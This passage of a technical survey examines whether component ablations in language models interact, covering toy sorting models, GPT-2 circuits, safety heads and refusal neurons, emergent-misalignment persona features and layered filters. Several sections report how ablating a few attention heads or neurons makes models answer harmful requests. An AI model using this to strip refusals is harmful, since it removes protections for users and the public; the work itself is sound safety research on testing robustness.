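Joint ablations measure interactions more directly. The largest reported effect is in Ye's *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026). Ye trained ten tiny transformers, each with 16 attention heads and 4 feed-forward layers, to sort lists of three to seven numbers, and tested them on longer lists. Ye used the term "gradient bloats" for components that ranked much higher by gradient size than by the damage from ablating them singly. Removing one bloat lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, whereas removing a model's bloats together lowered it by 43.8 points.

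The joint damage was roughly four times what the individual results predict, rather than the 14 times that Ye reports. Ye's figure is the joint damage divided by the average damage from one component, but removing several components should do more damage than removing one even if they don't interact. Ye counted 35 heads as bloats in the ten models, or 3.5 per model, and adding up their single effects predicts a loss of about 11 points. The ratio was similar in a separate test where Ye removed two bloats from each model. Accuracy fell by 25.4 points, against a prediction of about 6.

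Results varied widely across the ten models. In one, removing bloats one at a time raised accuracy by half a percentage point on average, but removing them together lowered it from 73% to zero. In another, removing them one at a time lowered accuracy by 9 points on average, and removing them together lowered it by 14, less than two independent components would cause.

The design also makes a high ratio more likely. A component counted as a bloat partly because ablating it alone did little damage, which keeps the predicted total low. Ye scored a list as correct only if every number was in the right place, and an all-or-nothing score, like a refusal rate, can make independent contributions look like an interaction.

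Ye concludes that gradients overestimate the importance of these components. The joint ablations suggest instead that the gradients correctly identified components that matter as a group, and that ablating them one at a time missed this.

### Choosing a later year

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied how GPT-2 small continues sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible answer is a number above 32. In one important feed-forward layer, they could ablate most of the 3,072 neurons individually with almost no effect. No neuron made the comparison alone, but the summed outputs of the ten most important ones gave a rough version of it. Small contributions can add up in this way without any interaction between the neurons.

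Vaidyanathan and colleagues did find interactions between whole feed-forward layers on this task. They mean-ablated layers 0 to 3 singly and in pairs, and scored the model by the average logit of the valid year endings minus the average logit of the others. Ablating layers 1 and 2 together, the pair described earlier, caused damage of 1.107, which is 24% more than the sum of their single damages. The interactions for all six pairs were as follows.

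| Pair of layers | Interaction |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.286 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.391 |
| 0 and 3 | −0.361 |
| 1 and 2 | +0.216 |
| 1 and 3 | −0.039 |
| 2 and 3 | +0.134 |

Hanna and colleagues had described these layers as a chain in which each layer relies on the ones before it, except that layer 2 doesn't rely on layer 1. A chain should produce negative interactions, and four of the six are negative. The largest positive interaction is between layers 1 and 2, the exception in the chain. Resample ablation gave the same signs for all six interactions.

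Layer 2's pairwise interactions with the other three layers sum to −0.04 because the positive and negative terms nearly cancel. Unless larger groups of layers also interacted, a tester who removed the other three together would find layer 2's importance almost unchanged, and layer 2 would seem to work independently of them.

### Name completion in a larger model

Khemais tested name completion in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with five pairs of names. For each pair, an automatic search through 364 heads and feed-forward layers picked six components that restored the right answer when patched. Three of the five circuits contained both a head and a feed-forward layer, and the three pairs of components described earlier came from these circuits. In each one, Khemais zero-ablated the first head and the first feed-forward layer that the search had found. The smallest of the three interactions was negative,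 although the head came before the feed-forward layer in the network and the two were three layers apart.

The complete circuits are more informative than the pairs. For the prompts about Anna and Mike, restoring the six components fully recovered the answer, but removing them still left 76% of the difference between the model's responses to the two prompts. Other components can apparently supply much of the answer, although patching and ablation can also give different results when components do not interact.

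### Copying with induction heads

Induction heads let a model continue a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that came after it. *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, by Richard Wang, measures this ability with 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The model can't predict random tokens the first time, so any improvement on the repeat must come from copying.

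Wang used only the weights of GPT-2 small to group its heads into communities, comparing where each head writes with where later heads read. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's known induction heads. Mean-ablating those five removed 60.8% of the improvement, and ablating all 30 removed 94.7%. Random sets of 30 heads, matched layer by layer, removed a median of 1.9%. Ablating the corresponding communities also destroyed copying in other models, up to Pythia-2.8B in size.

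The other 25 heads do very little individually, and Wang concludes that they carry redundant machinery. They account for the remaining 34 points, an average of 1.4 points per head. Twenty-five independent heads with effects of that size would produce the same total, so the two percentages are consistent with either redundancy or many small contributions. Rushing and Nanda had the informal impression that induction heads don't get repaired.

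### Sizes side by side

The table collects these measurements. Its last column gives the interaction as a share of the summed single damages, where the data allow it. By the same measure, the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small had an interaction of +94%.

| Source | Model size | Task | Ablation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues | 7 billion | Recalling facts | Whole layers, resample | About 70% of the loss repaired in middle layers; no joint ablation |
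| Rushing and Nanda | Up to 7 billion | Ordinary text | Single heads, resample | Repair from none to more than complete; no joint ablation |
| *Every Ablation Is a Dose* | 7 to 9 billion (four models) | True or false verdicts | Core neurons and one other direction, graded doses | 68 of 81 directions respond to the core |
| Ye | Under 1 million (ten toy models) | Sorting numbers | Groups of components, mean (zero as a check on the rankings) | Roughly +300% |
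| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | 124 million | Choosing a later year | Two feed-forward layers, mean | +24% for layers 1 and 2 |
| Khemais | 1.5 billion | Name completion | One head and one feed-forward layer, zero | 7%, 12% and 33%, ignoring sign |
| *The Communication Map of a Transformer* | 124 million, repeated up to 2.8 billion | Copying random tokens | 5 or 30 heads, mean | 60.8% of copying lost with 5 heads, 94.7% with 30 |

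### How often interactions occur

This table does not give a general rate of interaction, because most of the researchers looked for interactions where they had some reason to expect them. Ye picked components with high gradients and small single effects. Ahmad and colleagues started from neurons that carried the verdict, and Khemais took pairs from circuits that the search had already found. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested every pair among four layers, but Hanna and colleagues had already shown that those layers were involved in the task.

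Interactions appear much weaker in the few random samples. Gong and colleagues found that a random set of heads was roughly additive on name completion, and Wang's random sets of 30 heads barely affected copying. These results make it unlikely that most groups of heads have large interactions on any given task. They are weak evidence about the components a safety tester cares about, though, because most randomly chosen heads have little to do with the task, so ablating them can add or hide little damage. Positive and negative interactions can also cancel within a large set, as the pair terms for layer 2 nearly do.

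Testing a random sample of pairs would take little compute in a small model. If 5% of the 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small interacted noticeably on some task, testing 300 random pairs would usually give an estimate between about 2.5% and 7.5%. It would make sense to draw extra pairs from heads that matter in the intact model or after other components are removed, because the interaction rate among those heads determines how much single ablation misses.

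It is also unclear how interactions change with model size. The most extreme ratio comes from toy models, and the pairs tested in pretrained models had interactions of a third of the single damages or less. The evidence from models with several billion parameters comes mainly from self-repair and the dose experiments. These show that components respond to each other's removal, but they seldom report the effect of removing a whole group together. The largest model in the table has 9 billion parameters. One result hints that interactions grow with size. The rankings from removing heads and from restoring them differ only because of interactions, and they agreed less in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 XL than in GPT-2 small. But that comparison covers only two tasks in one old family of models.

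## Refusal and misalignment inside the model

The measurements so far come from tasks with a known right answer, such as completing names and sorting numbers. Refusal takes longer to test because a model can apologise and then comply, or start to comply and then stop. Testers therefore often generate a whole reply after each ablation and have another model judge it. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that testing the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-2-7b-chat with full replies would take about 850 hours on one high-end GPU. At that rate, testing every pair of heads would take about 430,000 hours.

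### One head or several

Zhou and colleagues avoided most of this computation by searching without generating replies. For each harmful request, they ablated one head at a time and compared the model's next-token probabilities with those of the intact model. They scored each head by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. The intact model almost always refuses, so they took a large divergence as a move towards complying.

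When the highest-scoring head for each request was ablated, Llama-2-7b-chat answered 64% of harmful requests instead of 4%, averaged over three sets of requests. For Vicuna-7b, a model built on the same base, the share rose from 27% to 55%. The ablated head could differ from one request to the next, but ablating the same head for every request had about as large an effect in Llama-2, raising the share by 63 percentage points on one set and 58 on another.

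Single ablation clearly worked here. In another, smaller model, however, ablating every head one at a time left refusal unchanged.

Zhou and colleagues also searched for groups of up to five heads. In each round, they added the head that, when removed along with those already chosen, most changed the model's internal representation of harmful requests. Every round after the first starts with at least one head already removed, so this search can find some backup heads. Three interchangeable heads would not stand out, because removing one or two of them changes nothing.

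The table shows how much ablation raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-2 answered, in percentage points. One kind of ablation disrupts which tokens a head attends to, and the other shrinks the head's output.

| How they chose the heads | Ablation | Request set | 1 head | 2 heads | 3 heads | 4 heads | 5 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once for the whole set | Attention | Malicious Instruct | 63 | 68 | 72 | 70 | 66 |
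| Once for the whole set | Attention | JailbreakBench | 58 | 65 | 68 | 62 | 63 |
| Separately for each request | Output | Malicious Instruct | 7 | 20 | 32 | 24 | 28 |
| Separately for each request | Output | JailbreakBench | 3 | 18 | 41 | 45 | 44 |

In the top two rows, removing one head causes most of the damage, and removing others adds little. Removing more than three heads lowers the figure because the model starts to produce nonsense, which doesn't count as answering.

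The bottom two rows are very different. On JailbreakBench, the top head alone adds 3 points and three heads together add 41. A tester who stopped after one head would have concluded that it hardly mattered. The jump could come from redundancy or from the all-or-nothing score, or the second or third head might have done a lot of damage alone. Zhou and colleagues don't report the added heads' separate effects on these replies, so we can't calculate the interaction.

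The two kinds of ablation also produce top-ten lists of heads that overlap very little. Zhou and colleagues suspect that other parameters can preserve a head's influence after its removal, so some safety heads "may be mistakenly judged as unimportant".

### Spreading refusal over more heads

If a model's refusals depend on a few attention heads, an attack only has to bypass those heads. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, tried to spread refusal across more heads. They first ranked heads by how strongly each one writes along the refusal direction, which separates harmful prompts from harmless ones in the residual stream. They then removed growing sets of top-ranked heads from four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and had a judge model label the replies to 50 harmful prompts.

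Harmful replies became much more common as more heads were removed. But the sets ran to 50 or 100 of the about 1,000 heads in each model, so "a few heads" understates their size. Removing many heads also damaged the models in other ways. In Qwen-7B-Chat, the share of replies saying that the request was unclear rose from zero with 50 heads removed to 4% with 100 and 46% with 200. Huang and colleagues interpret this as confusion rather than a recovery of safety.

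They then trained each model further on refusals, randomly switching off half of its heads at each step. On ordinary requests, they left all the heads on. Afterwards, harmful replies increased much more slowly as heads were removed. Four kinds of jailbreak prompt had drawn harmful replies from the original models 38% to 100% of the time, and now did so 0% to 21% of the time. Refusals of harmless prompts changed by less than 3 percentage points in every model.

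The main results compare the retrained models with the originals, so they don't separate the benefit of switching off heads from that of extra refusal training. The slower rise in harmful replies might also mean the ranking of important heads is less accurate after retraining.

Still, if the method does what Huang and colleagues intend, it makes single ablation much less informative. Suppose a model refuses whenever its logit for refusing exceeds its logit for complying, and the difference is 2.0. In one version of the model, a single head contributes 3.0 and everything else contributes −1.0. Removing that head makes the model comply, so testing heads one at a time finds it. In another version, thirty heads contributing 0.1 each replace the single head. Removing any one of them leaves a difference of 1.9, so the model still refuses and testing heads one at a time finds none of them. It takes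 21 removals to make this version comply.

The thirty heads don't interact when the tester measures logits, because their contributions add. Training with missing heads may also create real redundancy, because it rewards the model for refusing with any random half of its heads. In either case, a tester who removed heads one at a time and found none important couldn't tell whether refusal was spread across many heads or depended on something else. Huang and colleagues could tell the difference only because they removed heads in sets.

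### Detection heads and refusal heads

Huang and colleagues found their safety heads mainly in the middle and later layers, and they note that Zhou and colleagues had found theirs mostly in the early ones. The two rankings may have picked up different stages of one process. *From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) describes such a process in six models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Detection heads, mostly in the early and middle layers, attend to the word that makes a request harmful. Safety neurons, which are feed-forward neurons that write along the refusal direction, then strengthen the signal. Refusal heads, which come later, also write along that direction.

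In a study published in September 2026, Chu and colleagues removed up to 5% of the heads or up to 3% of the neurons, either in order of their safety scores or at random, and measured how much the refusal heads still wrote along the refusal direction. Targeted removal sharply reduced this output in all six models, while random removal barely changed it. Removing safety neurons reduced it more than removing detection heads.

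The random baseline, averaged over ten draws, shows that general damage to the network doesn't explain the drop. The baseline also fits the earlier finding that most randomly chosen heads have little to do with any given task. But these curves can't show whether the components interact. In a model with 1,024 heads, the smallest removal, 1%, takes out ten heads together, and there are no single ablations to compare it with. The outcome is also an internal signal rather than refusal, so the curves don't measure how many harmful requests the damaged models would answer.

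A patching experiment by Chu and colleagues is more informative about interactions. They took pairs of prompts, one harmful and one neutral, that differ in one word, and swapped only the detection heads' outputs between them. Putting the neutral outputs into the harmful run tests what is lost without the heads' harm signal, while the reverse swap tests what that signal can do alone. The table gives each effect as a share of the normal difference between the two runs.

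| Model | Loss when the warning is removed | Gain when the warning is added | Gain minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.7% | 18.2% | +17.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 30.3% | 65.5% | +35.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 70.6% | +36.0 |
| Guanaco-7B | 31.1% | 39.4% | +8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3% | 51.5% | +20.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.5% | 59.8% | +40.3 |

Chu and colleagues use these figures as evidence that the detection heads drive the refusal heads. They don't calculate the difference in the last column, which is the heads' interaction with the rest of the network and is positive in all six models. Other components probably carry part of the same warning. The refusal heads' response could also level off once the warning is strong enough, which would also make the difference positive. In Llama-3, someone who only removed the warning would have concluded that these heads do almost nothing.

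### Strengthening components together

Chu and colleagues also strengthened the three groups of components, separately and in combination, to see whether the models would resist attacks better. This is one of the few safety experiments that report single and joint effects side by side. The table gives the percentage of replies to their strongest attack that a judge model rated safe.

| Model | Unchanged | Detection heads | Refusal heads | Safety neurons | Both head groups | All three groups | Interaction of the head groups |
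|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 14 | 37 | 54 | 23 | 89 | 27 | +12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 10 | 79 | 57 | 44 | 92 | 99 | −34 |
| Mistral-7B | 9 | 26 | 16 | 12 | 48 | 68 | +15 |
| Guanaco-7B | 10 | 17 | 26 | 44 | 41 | 71 | +8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 4 | 4 | 41 | 12 | 43 | +7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8 | 50 | 15 | 42 | 19 | 29 | −38 |

The interaction in the last column is the gain from strengthening both head groups minus the sum of the separate gains. The negative value for Llama-2 is mostly a ceiling effect, since the separate gains would add up to a safety rate of 126%. A ceiling effect can't explain the result for Qwen3, where strengthening the detection heads alone gives a safety rate of 50% and strengthening the refusal heads as well lowers it to 19%.

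Every group helps every model when strengthened alone, so someone testing one group at a time would choose to strengthen all three. But in Llama-3, strengthening both head groups gives a safety rate of 89%, and also strengthening the safety neurons lowers it to 27%. Chu and colleagues conclude that joint strengthening gives larger and more consistent gains. This is a fair description of the results under a weaker attack, but not of these two models under this one.

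However, strengthening a component isn't the reverse of removing it, because it can push activations beyond the range that later layers received in training. We therefore can't use these interactions to estimate how many hidden backups the models have.

### Fifty neurons and the form of a refusal

The best evidence that the effects of safety components simply add up comes from a study of feed-forward neurons by Liu, Li and Wu (April 2026). *Perturbation Probing* ranks neurons by the product of two numbers. The first, calculated from the weights, is how strongly a neuron's output favours a refusing first token over a complying one. The second is how much the neuron's activation changes when the prompt changes slightly.

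In Qwen3-4B, removing the top 50 of 350,208 neurons cut the lead of refusing over complying by 64% on the 16 prompts used to find them, and by 57% on 200 other prompts. Removing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed that lead by 0.2%.

About 80% of the replies to 520 harmful requests changed form, but Liu and colleagues classified only three as compliance, and all three contained disclaimers. The most common change was from a stock refusal to a warning that the act was illegal or unethical, and these warnings still appeared even after 500 neurons were removed. Another 18% of the replies became ambiguous, with some beginning a story or an article before turning away from the request.

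The measured effect of these neurons depends partly on the scoring, though. In a smaller test on the original prompts, Liu and colleagues removed the same 50 neurons and counted 12 of 14 refusals as flipped to compliance. They probably counted warnings differently in the two tests. A tester who looked only for stock refusals would conclude that safety had collapsed, while one who looked for usable harmful content would see almost no change.

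The surviving warnings suggest some redundancy between behaviours, with the model having another way to withhold help when the stock refusal is gone. Liu and colleagues think that attention and the direct path through the residual stream carry the warnings, but their method ranks only feed-forward neurons. To find what carries the warnings, someone would have to search the model again with the 50 neurons switched off and include attention heads in the search.

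An average over all harmful requests can also hide differences between topics. Removing the 50 neurons made the model refuse more clearly on 7 of 17 prompts about suicide. The most important neuron for refusals in general wasn't among the top 500 for that topic.

### The pair test

Liu and colleagues also removed neurons in pairs. For each pair they calculated

ε = |D(A and B) − D(A) − D(B)| / |D(A and B)|

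where D is the change in the lead of refusing over complying. This is the size of the interaction as a share of the joint damage, ignoring its sign. It is 0 if the effects add exactly. For the redundant pair of heads at the start of this report, it would be 0.80/0.90, or 0.89.

They took the 15 top-ranked neurons in each of four models, which gives 105 pairs per model.

| Model | Average effect of one neuron | ε, same layer | ε, different layers |
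|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.559 | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.186 | 0.064 | 0.259 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.069 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.028 | 1.48 | 0.74 |

In Qwen3-4B, the interaction averaged 0.022 over all the pairs Liu and colleagues counted, so the effects of these neurons add up almost exactly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the interaction between neurons in different layers averaged about a quarter of the joint damage. Liu and colleagues treat the results from the other two models as noise because the individual neurons had hardly any effect.

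The effects of removing neurons in the same layer should be nearly additive, because the neurons all receive the same input and removing one doesn't change what another does. The additivity within a layer that Liu and colleagues call exact is exact only for the layer's own output. Later layers respond to the sum of that output and everything else in the residual stream, and their response need not be linear.

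Larger removals in Qwen3-4B were also close to additive. Of the 50 neurons, 22 promote refusing and 28 suppress complying. The damage from removing both groups together was within 12.6% of the sum of the damage from removing each group separately. Adding up each neuron's direct contribution in the intact model predicted the effect of removing all 50 with an error of 3.7%, which suggests that the rest of the model did little to compensate. However, most of the neurons are in the last fifth of the layers, so few later layers could have compensated.

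The same prediction was less accurate in Llama-3.2-3B. Removing 50 neurons did 11% more damage than predicted, and removing 1,000 did 37% more, although by then about half of the replies were degraded. The prediction uses only direct contributions, so the excess could include each neuron's individual effects through later layers as well as interactions between neurons.

Removing the top-ranked neurons had no effect on refusal in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma 4, but caused a 39% drop in Gemma-3-4B. Liu and colleagues believe that Gemma-2's neurons carry a safety signal, but that attention cancels it before it can affect how the reply starts. Their standard ranking also needs a correction for models with Gemma's arrangement of normalisation steps, because it otherwise picks false positives. A result of zero could therefore mean that neurons don't matter in these models, that other components compensate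 for their removal, or that the ranking chose the wrong ones.

### Why the pair test can't find backups

Qwen3-4B has about 61 billion pairs of neurons, so nobody could test them all. Liu and colleagues chose their 105 pairs from the 15 neurons that stood out most in the intact model. That selection may miss a dormant backup, because the proof by Gong and colleagues shows that such a backup can leave no trace in tests of the intact model.

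They then dropped pairs from the Qwen3-4B average if neither neuron had a clear effect alone. This makes sense statistically, because dividing one tiny number by another gives meaningless ratios. But it also removes pairs whose components look minor separately and matter together, like the heads in the opening example, with a damage of 0.05 each. The figure of 0.022 therefore shows that visible effects add up in one model, but it is almost no evidence about pairs in which neither neuron has a visible effect alone.

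Liu and colleagues partly concede this, saying that the test "cannot rule out additivity violations on distributed circuits" whose individual effects are too small to distinguish from noise. They still cite additivity within layers as support for the general assumption that a network's parts combine in simple ways.

The two noisy models deserve more attention for the same reason. Strong redundancy would produce a ratio of about 0.9, but noise can too when the joint damage is tiny, and noise probably explains most of these pairs. A list of the joint damages would distinguish the two cases.

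Liu and colleagues found a clear interaction in Qwen3.5-2B, one of the noisy models, when they tested whether it corrects a user's false statement. The pair test on refusal had not indicated this interaction. Removing one neuron stopped the correction on 1 of 16 prompts, removing another stopped it on 2, and removing both stopped it on 5. However, the numbers are small, and a yes-or-no score can make additive effects look like an interaction.

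An appendix result is even harder to reconcile with additivity. Liu and colleagues chose four sets of neurons that barely overlapped, each tied to a different position in the first few tokens of a refusal, and counted how many of 16 prompts the model complied with after each removal.

| Model | Each set removed separately | Sum | All four removed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 6, 1, 1, 0 | 8 | 15 |
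| Llama-3.1-8B | 0, 0, 14, 0 | 14 | 1 |

In Qwen, the joint removal had nearly twice the effect expected from the separate removals. In Llama, removing three apparently harmless sets along with the harmful one almost eliminated the compliance. Liu and colleagues don't explain the reversal. The larger removal may have damaged the text too much for it to count as compliance, or some of the other neurons may have been needed to produce a compliant reply. Either way, a tester could not have predicted the joint results from the separate ones.

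Nobody has yet removed safety heads and refusal neurons from the same model, separately and together, in a full factorial comparison. Liu and colleagues describe combining the two methods as the natural next step for models in which safety is widely distributed. Chu and colleagues come closest, but they strengthen the components instead of removing them.

### Persona features, one at a time

A model that refuses harmful requests can become harmful through further training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious replies to unrelated questions, a phenomenon they named emergent misalignment. Researchers have mostly looked for its causes in learned features rather than attention heads.

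In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI started with a sparse autoencoder that had 2.1 million features. They took the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after harmful training and steered the model with each one separately, adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations or subtracting it. They kept the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment, adjusting the steering strength so that no more than 10% of the replies became incoherent.

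The strongest feature, called the toxic persona, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm or satire.

The researchers' main results don't include steering several features together, so we don't know whether the ten features add up, substitute for each other or depend on each other. Different kinds of harmful training produced different mixtures of bad behaviour, and none matched the effect of any single feature, which suggests that combinations matter. The researchers say it may take deeper study to learn how the features "interact with each other".

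The features' directions are also more similar to one another than those of random features. Steering with one therefore pushes the model partly along the others, so a single-feature test doesn't fully isolate that feature.

Testing every pair of the ten selected features would take only 45 tests, in addition to the ten single-feature tests. This would show how those ten features combine, but it would miss any feature among the original 1,000 candidates that causes misalignment only alongside another, because such a feature would have failed the single-feature test and not been selected. Testing every pair of the original candidates would take nearly half a million tests.

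### Causing misalignment and suppressing it

Adding a feature to a healthy model and subtracting it from a misaligned one are different tests, as are restoring and removing a component. Adding features one at a time can miss those that cause misalignment only in pairs, and subtracting them one at a time can miss redundant ones.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, published in August 2026, reports both tests in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The researchers picked 126 features by reading descriptions of what each one responds to. When added one at a time, 25 of them caused coherent misalignment. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned replies 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful training. Fifty random features per model, drawn from those whose activity had shifted most, had almost no effect.

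A feature's strength at causing misalignment did not predict its strength at suppressing it. Subtracting the features that were best at causing misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B did not consistently suppress it. Another Gemma 2 feature cut misalignment to nearly 1%, whichever kind of harmful data the model was trained on.

Redundancy would produce this pattern, but the researchers suggest a simpler explanation, which is that subtracting a feature works best when the harmful training made the model misaligned through that same feature. A feature may be able to cause misalignment without having caused it in this case.

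The strong cures are evidence against complete redundancy, since subtracting one feature was sometimes enough. But besides switching a feature off, a strong subtraction can push the activations well below their normal level and oppose several related features at once. Subtracting pairs of features that each failed to cure the models would help to separate these explanations. If a pair succeeds, redundancy becomes much more likely. The study's main experiments steer with only one feature at a time.

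### Blocking a set of features

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, did act on many features together. They used 20 features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and discouraged the model from using them during training on harmful advice. The training minimised

task loss + λ × Σ (unwanted change in feature k)²

where the unwanted change is zero unless the feature moves from its original value in the direction associated with misalignment. Like the LASSO, this charges for several terms together. Unlike the LASSO, it doesn't select them, because the list of 20 is fixed before the training starts.

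They chose the 20 features by testing each candidate alone and ranking it by how much misalignment it caused when added plus how much it reduced when subtracted. One version keeps only features that do both. That rule could reject both redundant features and features that work only in pairs.

The selection still worked well in practice. Training on bad financial advice normally made 40% of the model's replies to unrelated questions misaligned. A moderate penalty on the 20 selected features reduced this to 21%, and a very strong one reduced it to 2.8% but left 12% of replies incoherent. The same features also worked for other kinds of harmful advice. Across six subjects, one setting cut misalignment by 93% on average while raising the share of incoherent replies by less than 3 percentage points. Penalising random features did not achieve this.

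Blocking more features reduced misalignment further. We would expect this if the features contribute separately, but also if some of them substitute for others. Ustaomeroglu and Qu compare sets of different sizes, but their main results don't include the effect of blocking each feature alone, so we can't compare the sum of those effects with the effect of blocking the features together.

The most relevant result is that misalignment gradually returned with longer training, even under strong penalties. It also returned when all the layers after the blocked one were frozen, so it didn't depend on changes to those layers. Replacing the activations at the blocked layer with the original model's removed the misalignment again, which suggests that the harmful signal was already present at that layer, in a form that the 20 features didn't cover.

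Ustaomeroglu and Qu then repeated their feature search on the model in which misalignment had returned. At the same layer, they found new features that could control misalignment and that the search of the ordinary misaligned model had not selected. When they trained again with both the old and the new features blocked, misalignment stayed lower throughout. The second search is the training equivalent of looking for backups after removing the primary components.

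This result doesn't show that these features were backups from the start, because the weights kept changing and the model had time to learn a substitute. The new features may have had no connection with misalignment until the penalty discouraged the usual route. Researchers could test this by suppressing them in a model that had the same harmful training without blocking, both alone and together with the original 20. If suppressing both sets reduced misalignment by more than the sum of the reductions from suppressing each, that would mean the alternative route existed before the first was blocked.

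## Testing whole safety measures and training ingredients

Developers often use an ablation study of the whole system to justify adding an input filter, running another round of refusal training or using a cleaner dataset. Testing these measures one at a time can mislead them in the same ways as testing parts of a network, such as attention heads, one at a time.

### Two filters

Suppose a developer puts two filters in front of a model, and each misses 10% of harmful requests. If the misses are independent, the two filters together miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Removing either one raises this to 10%, so an ablation study would show that both matter. If the filters miss exactly the same requests, together they still miss 10%, and removing either one changes nothing. A developer who tested them one at a time would call both useless, but removing both would let every harmful request through.

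Most real pairs fall somewhere between these cases. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. If the filters miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same requests, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If each filter misses 10%, the probability that both miss is 1% + 9% × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. At a correlation of 0.5 this is 5.5%, so dropping either filter raises the miss rate by 4.5 percentage points.

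The interaction formula makes even the independent filters look redundant. Removing one lowers the share of requests stopped by 0.09 and removing both lowers it by 0.99, so the interaction is 0.81. For the identical filters it is 0.90. Both values are large because either filter alone would stop most requests. Comparing two filters' joint miss rate with the product of their separate miss rates is a better way to find out whether they tend to miss the same requests.

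### Running half of the combinations

A full factorial design tests every combination of measures, so two measures need four runs and five need 32. The main effect of a measure is the average score with it on minus the average score with it off. Every run contributes to the estimate of every effect, including all the interactions between measures.

A fractional factorial design saves runs by testing only a balanced selection of combinations. This causes aliasing, where two effects produce the same pattern across the selected runs, so no analysis of those runs can separate them. *Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019) gives the smallest example, with three factors in four runs. The third factor is on exactly when the first two are both on or both off.

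Suppose A and B are filters that each stop every harmful request, and C is a round of training that does nothing. The four runs would give these results.

| Filter A | Filter B | Training C | Harmful requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | On | 100% |
| On | Off | Off | 100% |
| Off | On | Off | 100% |
| Off | Off | On | 0% |

C has no effect, but the average is 50% with C on and 100% with C off, which makes C look very harmful. The difference comes entirely from the redundancy of A and B. Testing all eight combinations would give an average of 75% with or without C.

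Experimenters usually choose the selection so that main effects are aliased only with interactions among many factors, and they assume those interactions are small.

### Five training changes

Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, applied such a design to language models in November 2026. The models were small, with about 51.5 million parameters active at a time, and each trained on about 300 million tokens. The experiment had five switches:

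- G, a gate on the output of each attention layer, paid for by narrowing the feed-forward layers;
- M, an optimiser called Muon;
- S, extra normalisation;
- E, a mixture of experts, in which each token uses only some of the feed-forward units;
- H, a hybrid that replaces six of the eight attention layers with another kind of memory, Gated DeltaNet.

Write +1 for on and −1 for off. Sengupta ran the combinations for which

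x_G × x_M × x_S × x_E × x_H = +1

These are the combinations with one, three or five changes switched on, which are 5 + 10 + 1 = 16 of the 32. Each ran with two random seeds. The rule is written I = GMSEH, the design's defining relation, and the aliases follow from it. Any switch multiplied by itself is 1, so multiplying both sides by G gives G = MSEH, and multiplying that by M gives GM = SEH. The measured effect of the gate therefore includes the interaction among the other four changes, and each pair interaction includes the interaction among the other three.

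The outcome was loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts new text, in units called nats. The table gives the main effects and the six pair effects that exceeded Sengupta's noise margin of 0.0043. Negative main effects are improvements. A positive pair effect means two changes help less together than the sum of their separate effects.

| Effect | First seed | Second seed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
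| E (experts) | −0.0964 | −0.1001 | −0.0983 |
| M (Muon) | −0.0486 | −0.0526 | −0.0506 |
| H (hybrid) | −0.0369 | −0.0361 | −0.0365 |
| S (normalisation) | −0.0190 | −0.0198 | −0.0194 |
| G (gate) | +0.0021 | +0.0015 | +0.0018 |
| M with H | +0.0106 | +0.0139 | +0.0122 |
| G with M | +0.0108 | +0.0124 | +0.0116 |
| S with E | −0.0124 | −0.0099 | −0.0111 |
| M with E | −0.0094 | −0.0090 | −0.0092 |
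| G with E | −0.0073 | −0.0063 | −0.0068 |
| G with S | −0.0063 | −0.0041 | −0.0052 |

The large gains mostly added together. The largest pair effect was about an eighth of the benefit of the experts, and the model with all five changes had the lowest loss of the 16 models with both seeds. Someone who had tested the experts, the optimiser and the hybrid separately would have been right to use all three.

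The interactions matter more for the smaller changes. A pair effect of 0.012 means that switching on one change alters the benefit of the other by 0.024, which is more than the average benefit of the extra normalisation.

The gate is the clearest example of a component whose benefit mostly disappears when it is combined with others. Added alone to the plain model, it cut loss by 0.019, about as much as the normalisation does on average. Across the selected combinations, its average effect was +0.0018, indistinguishable from zero. A developer who tested the gate only against the plain model would have kept it.

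The pair effects don't explain why. If there were no larger interactions, the gate's effect in the plain model would be its main effect minus its four pair effects. With the first seed, that is 0.0021 − 0.0014 = +0.0007, but the measured effect was −0.019. The gap is about four times what noise between runs would typically produce. So interactions among three or more changes, which the design assumes are small, are probably involved. Sengupta likewise says the results don't identify which other change reduces the gate's benefit.

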